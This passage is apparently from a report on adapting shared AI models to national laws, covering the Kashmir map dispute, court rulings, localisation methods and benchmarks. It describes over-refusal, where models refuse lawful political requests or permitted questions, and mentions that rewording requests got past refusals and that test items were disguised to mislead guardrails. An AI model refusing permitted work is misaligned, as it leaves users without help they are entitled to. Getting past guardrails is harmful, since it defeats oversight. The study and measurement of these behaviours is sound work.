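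The notation assumes that someone can list the allowed replies, which is hard when a law refers only to "Vietnamese cultural values". It also assumes that a model always gives the same reply to a question, but a real model's answers may vary. *Whose Truth?* (2025) proposes a definition that allows for this variation. For every question and place, the difference between the distribution of a system's answers and the locally appropriate distribution must stay below a set limit. Someone still has to decide what is locally appropriate, which is what the two sides in a territorial dispute disagree about.

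### A map of Kashmir

The students in Delhi and Lahore who ask for a map are a good test of these conditions. Their request has four obvious replies. The table assumes that sending a map in a chat counts as publishing it under Indian law, but it is uncertain whether it does.

| Reply | Allowed in India | Allowed in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| India's official map | Yes | No |
| Pakistan's official map | No | Yes |
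| Map with dashed lines around Kashmir | No | No |
| No map | Yes | Yes |

Both map laws are prohibitions, and neither requires a chatbot to supply a map. A model that behaves the same everywhere can therefore comply with both by refusing to draw one. But then a student in Nepal or Norway, where neither law applies, gets no map either.

If the core instead requires the model to help with ordinary geography homework, C no longer includes "no map." A uniform model is then impossible because no remaining reply is allowed in both countries. Separate layers still work because each student gets the official map of their own country.

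If the core also requires the same facts everywhere, including the same borders, even separate layers cannot satisfy both India's and Pakistan's laws, because each country bans the other's map. Either the core has to let the model omit the map, or the company has to break a law or leave one of the markets. OpenAI's localisation policy would allow the omission if the model disclosed it.

Under a less rigid reading of "the same facts," the model could show each student the official map required in their country, label it as that government's map, and add the same sentences in both places about who claims and who controls which parts of Kashmir. The maps would differ, but both students would learn that the border is disputed. This is probably the best available compromise, although it carries some legal risk. The Indian act, as the Uttar Pradesh Police reproduce it, also covers words. Anyone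 who questions India's frontiers in a way likely to harm the country's safety or security faces up to three years in prison. A neutral sentence about Pakistan's claim seems unlikely to meet that test, but a cautious company might leave it out.

Pakistan's law is also hard for a chat model to follow in practice. The 2020 amendment requires individuals and firms to have their maps "vetted and cleared" by the Survey of Pakistan, the national mapping agency, before they use or circulate them. A model that writes the code for a new map each time cannot get every version cleared in advance. A Pakistani layer would have to make the model fetch a map the agency had already approved instead of drawing one.

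Online maps work in much the same way. *Apply custom geopolitical views*, from the mapping company HERE, explains how customers can switch between versions of one shared map. By default, the map shows disputed borders as dashed lines. One line of code changes it to the Indian view, and replacing "in" with "pk" in that line gives the Pakistani view. The roads and towns stay the same. But the customer has to choose the view, so a developer in Mumbai who forgets that line will display a map that does not match India's official one.

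Google itself chooses which version to show. In 2020, users in Pakistan and every other country except India saw Kashmir's outlines marked as disputed, according to The Week's *Google Maps marks Kashmir's outlines as disputed when seen from outside India* (2020). Google handles disputed names in a similar way, although a company can show two names for a lake far more easily than two official borders on one map. When the US government renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in August 2026, Google showed American users the new name, Canadians the old one, and users outside North America both, as Desai and Wilson (2026) reported in *Google maps changes Lake Ontario to ‘Lake America’ for U.S. users*.

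India enforces its view of its borders against foreign services. In April 2025 its government told Google to remove Ablo, a Chinese video chat app with just over 10,000 downloads, from its app store because of how the app depicted Jammu and Kashmir, Ladakh and other territory, according to Eastern Mirror's *Government directs Google to remove Chinese app for showing wrong map* (2025). India's demands also extend to maps published elsewhere. In September 2026 its foreign ministry insisted that a proposed world map with UN backing follow India's official borders, as Outlook India's *UN-backed Proposed World Map Must Depict J-K, Ladakh* (2026) reported. This was a diplomatic demand, not a court order. If India turned it into a law with worldwide reach, the Pakistani layer would have to satisfy both countries, and the only reply left in the table would be to provide no map.

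### How far a court's order can reach

In *Google v CNIL*, the EU Court of Justice ruled on 24 September 2019 that EU law did not require Google to remove certain search results about individuals from all its versions worldwide. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google for refusing to do so. The court required Google to remove the links from its versions for all EU countries and to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. But it added that EU law did not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

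Nine days later the court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, had sued over a Facebook post that called her a "corrupt oaf". Facebook blocked the post in Austria only. The court held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respected international law.

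Together, the judgments allow worldwide orders in some cases without making them the general rule. The wording in *Google v CNIL* helps developers of national layers, because measures that "seriously discourage" access need not be perfect. If other courts took the same approach to chatbots, a company would not automatically be at fault when a user disguised their location.

The Austrian case is harder to apply to a chatbot, which rarely produces the same sentence twice. The court allowed orders against "equivalent" content, but only where the platform would not have to make an independent assessment of each new post. A guardrail could probably recognise one specific accusation against one named politician, but enforcing a general rule against insulting politicians would require the kind of judgment the court wanted to avoid.

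Courts have begun to apply national law to AI output, but they have not yet decided whether a court may dictate a chatbot's answers in other countries. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a copyright case over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output rather than the user.

An order that applies to one country can affect users worldwide, depending on how the developer implements it. If a court orders a change for Germany and the developer retrains the shared model, users in Canada get the change too. To limit the change to Germany, the developer needs a system prompt, a guardrail or a separate copy of the model that is used only there.

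### The American warning against uniform policies

The United States has objected to that kind of spillover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and on 21 August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to technology companies about foreign laws on online content and encryption, including the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The 14 recipients the FTC named include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all offer AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The letter discusses online platforms and does not mention chatbots, although its reasoning could extend to them.

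Ferguson worried that companies might simplify their work by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions", and so restrict what Americans can say or read even where the foreign law did not require it. He argued that this could violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In his view, it could be deceptive because Americans do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, and may be misled if it does so without telling them. It could also be unfair because applying one country's restrictions to people outside that country may harm consumers.

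If this theory is right, it rules out the easiest way to offer a uniform model, which is to refuse every question that is sensitive anywhere. Those refusals would satisfy all the foreign prohibitions but could be unlawful in the United States. A company would then need an American version without the foreign restrictions, which means separate layers. The rule would be awkward to test because it depends on the company's motive. Refusing to write an insulting poem about a king could be a breach if the company was trying to please the king's government, but legal if the company objects to insulting poems in general.

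The letters were warnings, not rulings, and critics doubt that the theory would succeed in court. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the FTC would have to show a legally recognised harm that consumers could not avoid. This is already difficult in privacy cases and probably harder for restrictions on speech. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains the American government, not foreign governments or private companies. There is also no separate legal claim for "censorship" that the FTC could use to establish the harm.

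Companies may change their behaviour anyway, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a note by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises companies to be cautious about applying uniform content policies to American users. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that companies could avoid trouble either by treating the American market separately or by telling users prominently which restrictions come from abroad.

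Disclosure is cheaper, since the company can keep one model and add a notice. But the company has to know which restrictions to disclose, which is difficult when they are spread through a model's training. The Oversight Board, for example, could not find the cause of the refusals it measured. Ridgway and colleagues note that some foreign laws may also forbid the company to reveal a government's demand. Its only remaining option would then be the separate American version.

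## Ways to add national requirements to a shared model

A company that wants to keep one country's restrictions out of answers to users elsewhere has to decide where in the system to put them. The smallest change is to add a paragraph of instructions, and the largest is to use a different model. Larger changes can affect behaviour more deeply, but they are usually harder to inspect, update and remove. Companies can also combine several methods.

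### System prompts and retrieval of local law

A national system prompt is ordinary text. For users in India, it might tell the model to show only the Survey of India's map and to name the government that published it. The model predicts each word from all the text before it, including this instruction, so its answer usually follows the instruction, but not always.

A regulator can easily check the text of a prompt if the company shares it, but reading it does not show how well the model follows it. The operator can rewrite or delete the prompt in minutes, and the old text leaves no trace in the model. Each country's prompt mainly requires people's time to write and test it, plus some computing. With a 1,000-word prompt and a million conversations a day, the model processes a billion extra words daily, although the provider can avoid much of that work by storing the processed text.

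A system prompt has room for a few rules but not for all of a country's laws. With *retrieval*, software searches a collection of local laws for passages relevant to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. When parliament amends a law, the operator replaces the document. An inspector can see exactly which passages the model received. Most of the cost per country comes from collecting the laws and keeping them current.

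A model given the right law may still apply it to the wrong country. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios that name no country and asked how the laws of China, California and Germany would treat each one. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in Germany it may depend on a legal representative's consent, and in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

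The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3% of the time. In the hardest task, the models had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its outcome from a pool of candidates. GPT-5.6 got every match right in only 43.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 86.9%. The models also had to cite the laws behind their answers. When wrong answers got no credit and credit for right answers was scaled by the quality of their citations, no model averaged more than 52.1%.

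Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Retrieval helped models choose the right answer in some settings but raised the combined score only slightly. Training small models further with LoRA (explained below) raised the combined score substantially.

The comparison is probably biased towards training. Each legal issue had seven versions of the facts, and the researchers kept each version entirely in either the training or the test questions, but the same issue could appear in both. A model could therefore learn in training which statute goes with an issue and use that in the test. The search tool also relied on matching words, and a better one might have found more of the right laws. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model with access to local law will keep three countries' rules apart.

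### Models trained to follow a written configuration

Developers normally train a model to follow one fixed safety policy, so it may ignore a customer's different policy or refuse requests the customer allows. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model once to follow whatever safety policy appears in its system prompt. The developer can then serve customers with different policies without retraining the model for each one.

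The policy, called a *safety config*, describes in plain language what the model may and may not write, sometimes in fine detail. A games company's config allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, a comparison model wrote about cold beer and wine. The model trained to follow configs wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea, which met the request without breaking the rule.

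#### How the training works

Zhang and colleagues began with about 40,000 prompts from two safety datasets and sorted the risks in them into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. They paired each prompt with several configs, some of which allowed its risk while others banned it. The same prompt could therefore require opposite answers, so the model had to use the config.

Language models wrote a range of answers to each pair, and other models checked which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the request. Every answer received penalty points: a few for risky content the config allowed, more for failing to address the request, and the most for banned content. The preferred answer in each training example contained nothing banned, and the rejected one had a higher penalty.

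This produced 122,000 training pairs. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

#### The score and the results

To measure the result, judges give each answer a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and a safety score *f* of 1 if it obeys the config or −1 if it does not:

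CoSA-Score = average of (h × f) over all test answers

A helpful answer that follows the config raises the score, a helpful answer that violates it lowers the score, and a refusal counts as zero. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, which is a sensible check on over-refusal.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, on types of config that appeared in the training.

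| Setup | CoSA-Score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, with five sample answers | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Config in the prompt, with the model filtering its own answers | 0.171 | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained to follow configs | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained to follow configs, with the model filtering its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

Compared with using the prompt and sample answers, training nearly doubled the share of useful, permitted answers but almost tripled the share of breaches. On types of config the model had not seen in training, breaches rose to 8.0%. A games company might accept more breaches in exchange for more useful answers, but a government that jails people for publishing the wrong map probably would not. The score does not reflect this difference because one good answer can cancel out one breach. The models also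 date from 2024, and newer ones follow long instructions better, so special training may now add less.

#### Who may edit the configuration

Because a model that follows any config will also follow a bad one, Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer review each config. An authorised person at the customer, such as a safety expert, drafts the config, and the developer examines it and makes any necessary changes. The developer then supplies a version of the service with the approved config fixed, and ordinary users cannot write one.

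The review was designed for corporate customers and becomes more awkward when the customer is a state. A government is unlikely to give a foreign company a veto over its laws, but a company that loads any configuration a government sends can't preserve a common core.

Inspectors can read the config and the operator can replace it in minutes, as with a system prompt. The developer pays for the special training once, then pays only to write, review and test a few pages for each additional country. Deleting a country's config removes its rules but doesn't affect the model's ability to follow other configs.

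### Guardrails that read a written policy

OpenAI applied a similar idea to guardrails in October 2025, when it released two downloadable models called gpt-oss-safeguard. A conventional guardrail learns one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires new examples and more training. Each time gpt-oss-safeguard runs, it takes in a written policy and the message or answer to check. It reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict with an explanation.

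For the Pakistani map law, the policy might allow an answer to include a map of Pakistan only if the Survey of Pakistan has cleared it. The guardrail would read the policy and the main model's draft, then label the draft as allowed or banned. If the draft is banned, the operator's own software has to block it, replace it with an approved map or send it back to the main model for another attempt.

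A regulator could download the same guardrail, load the same policy and check which answers fail, even if the main model's weights remain secret. The guardrail's explanations make disputed verdicts easier to discuss, though they may not show what caused the verdict. The operator can edit the policy in minutes, and the developer can update the main model without rewriting the policy, but each should repeat its tests after a change.

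Writing a policy for another country takes little work, but the guardrail is a second model that has to read whatever it checks. OpenAI warns that this takes time and computing power, and in its own products it uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks than a model that works from a written policy. A small country may not have that many examples, which makes a written policy more attractive there.

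Guardrails suit prohibitions better than mandates, because a filter can block a forbidden sentence but can supply a required one only if the main model can write it. A filter also may not help with China's official test, which measures unfiltered output.

### Extra post-training and LoRA adapters

When instructions and filters are not enough, a developer can train the shared model further on sample answers, or on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for one country. The resulting model can express a different outlook even without instructions.

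Changing every weight would leave the developer with a full copy of the model for each country. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on, called an *adapter*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For one matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted version is:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

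B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the *rank*, is small, and α sets the strength of the adapter. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, so the two can be added, but training adjusts only the numbers in B and A.

Some matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for one of these matrices holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter of this rank for all the large matrices in the model's layers would have about 42 million numbers and take up roughly 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Adapters for forty countries would take up less than a quarter of the space needed for one copy of the model.

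The operator can quickly attach or remove an adapter, and can switch between adapters according to the user's country. Correcting one takes longer, because the developer has to change the examples, train again and repeat the tests. Inspecting one is also harder, because nobody can tell from its 42 million numbers how it will affect an answer about a border. An inspector needs the training data or a good set of test questions. An adapter also fits only the model it was trained for, so when the shared model changes, each country needs a new adapter or has to stay on the old model.

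#### PLURAL: training on a country's values

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make a model's answers reflect the values people in a country hold. It started from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, and kept the questions about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. It left out questions about factual perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.

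The first release covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, selected to match their country's population by sex, age and education. A language model turned each person's demographic details and survey answers into realistic requests for advice. For each request, it wrote one short reply that fitted the person's values and one that took a contrasting position. A second step expanded these replies into the kind of answer an assistant would give. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.

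The researchers trained separate adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on top of Llama 3.1 8B. Each used a rank of 16, roughly 18,000 examples and a single Nvidia H100 chip, so training took little compute by industry standards. They compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with scores from GLOBE, a separate study of managers' cultural values in 62 societies. The adapters narrowed the gap between the model's answers and the country's scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from narrowed the gap by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

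People in India, Brazil and Japan then compared answers from the adapted model and the original without knowing which model had written each one. They answered the question "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" The estimated probability of choosing the adapted model's answer was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not significantly different from chance.

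The 104 people in this comparison judged what was typical of their country, not which answer was better or which they agreed with. The researchers also chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, which made the differences easier to see but means the ratings do not cover everyday questions.

The adapted models also remained much more alike than the countries, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies instead of using DPO raised the figure to 30%, so part of the lost variation was due to the training method.

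PLURAL is based on people's survey answers, which may differ from what their government wants a model to say. The same technique would work with examples written by a ministry, and an inspector looking only at the adapter could not tell which source had been used. Following public opinion faithfully can also cause harm. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a respondent said men should have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes arguments for that view.

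### A separate national model

The most drastic method is to use a different model in one country. A developer can train one from scratch or connect an existing domestic model to the same app. Either way, little of the shared model's behaviour carries over. The developer chooses new training data, and the regulator may examine the model before release, but outsiders often see only its answers. A serious correction can require retraining the model and getting it approved again. The country also has to pay for most of the model's development and testing, unless it adopts one that somebody else has already paid for.

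Agarwal and colleagues describe regional models as often "fluent but foreign", meaning that they write the local language well but still reflect American cultural values. A state that pays for a national model to get different values may therefore still need extra post-training.

#### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple's AI service for Chinese iPhones is the closest large-scale example. Apple Intelligence's features include rewriting text, summarising messages and editing photos. According to AppleInsider, it reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024. Outside China, it can pass some requests to ChatGPT. In China, Apple kept the interface but arranged for other models to run behind it.

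Apple first needed a local partner. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that the Chinese government required local models on devices bought in China, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. Press reports at the time said Apple had considered companies including Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed a partnership with Apple that month, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*.

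Approval took much longer. At the end of March 2026, the service appeared by mistake on some Chinese iPhones and then vanished. City News Service reported that Apple blamed a software fault and said a launch would depend on regulatory approval. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote that the service had been "ready to go for months", according to eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)*.

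The Cyberspace Administration of China added Apple Intelligence to its list of approved providers on 15 July 2026. Alibaba confirmed the same day that Apple would build Alibaba's Qwen model into the service, and Baidu said it was also working on features with Apple (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*).

After registration, the industry ministry issued permits in October for adding Qwen and another Alibaba model, Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple released a test version to developers in early November and announced a public release for December. The public release had not yet happened when MacDailyNews published *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) on 2 December.

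The companies have confirmed only part of how the work is divided.

| Part | What it does | Confirmed | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own model | Runs on the phone | The regulator registered an on-device Apple service | Apple trained the model for China with Alibaba's support |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Answers broader questions, writes new text and analyses photos and documents | Apple and Alibaba announced these uses | Qwen also powers most of the other features |
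| Baidu | Helps develop features | Baidu said it was working with Apple | Baidu's technology handles search |
| Local filter | Checks content on the phone | No public confirmation from Apple or Alibaba | A Chinese company supplies it |

PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* attributes the claim that Apple trained its own Chinese model to a Reuters report, which it says gave no details of Alibaba's support. MacDailyNews credits Qwen with almost everything, including email summaries and removing objects from photos, but Apple's announcement, as described in China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), gives it a narrower role. Users can choose whether to turn Qwen on, and the phone asks for permission before sending it a question, document or image.

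Reports of a filter predate the registration. iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* relayed a South China Morning Post report that Alibaba would help build a system on the phone to analyse and modify Apple's models. The best later evidence is indirect. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) describes beta code that refers to a "security mechanism" from an unnamed local company. The phone would download and update it automatically and would process requests without sending them to Apple or that company. The code makes some kind of local component likely, but it does not show what the component blocks or who writes its rules.

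MacDailyNews adds, without giving a source, that iPhones sold in mainland China keep the Chinese version abroad. If so, Apple decides which country's requirements apply by where the phone was sold. An iPhone bought in Shanghai would still have China's restrictions in Toronto, where no Chinese territorial rule requires them.

Chinese users have waited more than two years for Apple features that Americans received in 2024, and the December release leaves out the rebuilt Siri assistant. MacDailyNews reports that the iPad and Mac versions still need separate approval. Apple evidently considers China worth the effort, but it is unlikely to do as much for a country with a few million iPhone users.

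### The five methods and the costs of fragmentation

The table compares the five methods by the four losses that fragmentation can cause. The entries are judgments based on how each method works, not results from testing them all on one model. A badly written system prompt could do more damage than a carefully made adapter.

| Method | Shared safety testing | Simultaneous updates | Same facts for everyone | Affordable access for small markets |
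|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or retrieval | Mostly survives, but each country's text needs tests | Easy to keep | Depends on the text, which inspectors can read | Low cost |
| Written configuration | Core tests still help, but each config needs its own | Possible if every new model has the special training | Depends on the config, which inspectors can read | Low cost once the developer has trained the model |
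| Policy-reading guardrail | Tests of the main model still apply to its drafts; the full system needs more | Possible, with a new check of the guardrail | Facts can disappear from answers, but the policy shows which ones | Cheap to write, with a running cost for every check |
| Extra training or an adapter | Testers must repeat much of the work because the weights change | Each new model needs a new adapter | Answers can shift in ways that are hard to see | Moderate cost, repeated with each new model |
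| Separate national model | Few results carry over | Each country has its own schedule | Any answer may differ | High cost, unless a suitable model already exists |

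## Testing whether a national layer works and stays contained

How much a national layer costs users and developers depends on how well it does its job and how far its effects spread. Testers can measure four things:

- *Compliance* is how often the model follows the national rule in the country that made it.
- *Over-refusal* is how often the model refuses requests that the rule allows.
- *Leakage* is how often the country's restrictions appear in answers to users elsewhere.
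- *Damage to unrelated behaviour* is how much worse the model becomes at everything else.

A government wants models to comply with its requirements, and China's standard also limits over-refusal. But a government has little reason to test for leakage, because the people affected by leakage live abroad.

A layer can score very well on compliance and badly on the other measures. Suppose a country bans insults to its president, and a developer trains its shared model to refuse to write them. Testers give the model the same requests before and after the training. The numbers in this example are invented.

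| Measurement | Test | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 200 requests for insults, from inside the country | 188 insults written | 4 insults written |
| Over-refusal | 200 permitted questions about the president, from inside the country | 3 refused | 74 refused |
| Leakage | 200 requests for insults, from countries that allow them | 5 refused | 121 refused |
| Unrelated behaviour | 500 tasks such as sums and recipes | 31 wrong | 58 wrong |

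The layer now prevents 98% of the insults, so a government that ran only the first test would approve it. But the model seems to have learned to avoid discussing the president altogether, and it refuses 37% of the permitted questions. It also refuses most of the requests from abroad, because everyone uses the same weights. The "before" column identifies failures that the layer didn't cause, since the original model already refused a few requests and got some sums wrong.

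If a model passes all 200 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, using the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tests. With a million such requests a year, that would mean 15,000 failures.

### Guardrails tested on rules from 13 jurisdictions

Testing compliance in many countries requires questions and correct answers for each country. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tried to derive both from official documents. They collected 17 regulatory sources from 13 jurisdictions and used GPT-5 to extract the rules from each article in its original language. This yielded 157 rules from the Chinese documents and 10 from Turkey's draft AI bill.

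Language models then wrote requests that broke each rule, along with closely matched requests that did not. Some versions hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The benchmark also includes answers from a model, many of them close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Five models from different companies labelled every item, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed. This left 51,000 items, 31,000 for training guardrails and 20,000 for testing them.

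Zhao and colleagues used the training items to build two guardrails called BabelGuard. The larger one, BabelGuard-7B, can take a written rule as input, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The table compares these two with Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories of harm and did not receive the national rules. Each cell gives the share of violations the guardrail caught, then the share of permitted items it flagged.

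| Guardrail | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

The last column matters most for a rule about what a model may say, and even the best guardrail in that column missed about half the violations. BabelGuard-7B caught more of the disguised requests than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it also flagged nearly one in five permitted ones. BabelGuard-7B recognised 92% of the requests that included text designed to mislead a guardrail, while gpt-oss-safeguard recognised 43%.

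BabelGuard-7B performed similarly across languages. It was graded by F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 on plain requests, from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese on disguised requests, and from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish on answers. However, the Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish tests all draw on the EU's AI Act, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how well the guardrail handles different laws.

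The guardrail is worse at enforcing new rules that it hasn't been trained on. The researchers withheld a tenth of the rules from the first stage of training, then gave the guardrail each missing rule in writing during the test. It caught 77% of the plain requests that broke these rules, while the finished guardrail, which had trained on all the rules, caught 99% overall. A country that amends its law may therefore get weaker enforcement until the developer retrains the guardrail.

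#### Models as authors and judges

BabelSafe's main weakness is that language models wrote both the rules and the labels. GPT-5 extracted the rules, rewrote some of the answers and was one of the five labellers. The labellers saw only the extracted rule, not the law behind it. If GPT-5 misread a clause, all five models could agree on a label that was legally wrong.

To check for this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction five times in five languages. 98.6% of the rules came out the same, but a model can misread a clause the same way every time. Legal professionals also gave the extracted rules an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, although they saw only ten samples per language.

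The researchers also asked people who spoke each language whether sampled items broke the stated rule. These raters agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 88.1% on plain requests but only 72.6% on answers. BabelGuard-7B had an F1 score of 0.66 on answers and gpt-oss-safeguard had 0.61, but the labels are too uncertain for this lead to mean much. The researchers dropped items on which the models disagreed, which probably also removed many of the cases a court would find hardest.

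Some of the sources are not law, including Turkish and Brazilian drafts, a voluntary American framework and Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Many of the rules concern process, such as human oversight, and the benchmark tests them with requests to get around the required safeguards. A good score on those items does not show that a model can handle a disputed border or express a required outlook.

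### Long policies with exceptions

BabelSafe usually gives a guardrail one rule at a time, but a national policy could contain dozens that affect one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply such a policy as a whole. The benchmark has 1,000 user-chatbot conversations and 3,000 policies, which contain 61,699 distinct rules. The model must list every rule a conversation breaks, typically about six.

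Each conversation comes with three policies. The easiest has about 16 rules that the model can apply separately. The next has about 29, including exceptions that suspend other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The hardest has about 33 and the same kind of structure, but uses invented terms so the model cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful. The table shows how often models listed exactly the right rules.

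| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is strict, because a guardrail that finds five of the six broken rules fails even though it would still block the answer. The developers have since released newer models, which may do better. But the drop between the first two columns is a bad sign for national policies, because laws are full of exceptions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked the context that ruled it out.

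Another common error by GPT-5.5 was to treat a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, as the chatbot's own view. This would matter even for a simple speech rule, because a guardrail that made the same mistake could block a history lesson for explaining the other side's claim to Kashmir.

gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on the second kind of policy when it checked one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions supplied, but this took about 29 checks per conversation instead of one. A country that wants reliable enforcement would do better to write a short policy.

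### Knowing where the user is from, and using it

A model may recognize that a local convention applies to the user and still not follow it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer in Celsius, whereas it should use Fahrenheit for an American user.

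The researchers wrote such conversations for ten countries. The best model in each family correctly named the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but it used the right units much less often. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones closed most of that gap.

Units are much simpler than laws or values, and the researchers tested mainly small or inexpensive models. Still, the result fits with CROSSLEX, where models given several countries' laws often matched them to the wrong outcomes. A developer should not take a correct answer to "Which country is this user in?" as evidence that the model will apply that country's rules.

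### How far restrictions travel

Chinese models provide most of the evidence on leakage, because many have public weights and their restrictions are easy to recognise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government in each request. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place.

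These requests were in English, so the restrictions were not limited to Chinese-language requests. A Canadian student who asks one of these models about a petition in Beijing could well encounter them. The four American models also refused requests about China more often (22.9%) than requests about the foreign country (0%). The study cannot show how much of either pattern is due to Chinese law.

The restrictions also went further than stopping protests, as the Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. The models could usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of answering them, the three that never refused this task recognised 95.2% of the criticism as harmless, meaning that it did not try to organise anyone. Rewording the requests recovered an answer in 74.5% of the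 cases that these models had first refused in English, so frequent refusal did not make the restrictions hard to avoid.

#### Across languages

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on which DeepSeek's R1 model gave a censored answer and other leading models did not. They translated the prompts and found that R1 censored its answers to 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Because they had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English, the English rate was 100% by design and no other language could exceed it. Still, the restriction also applied in languages that few of its intended users would write in.

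Other models show different patterns. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

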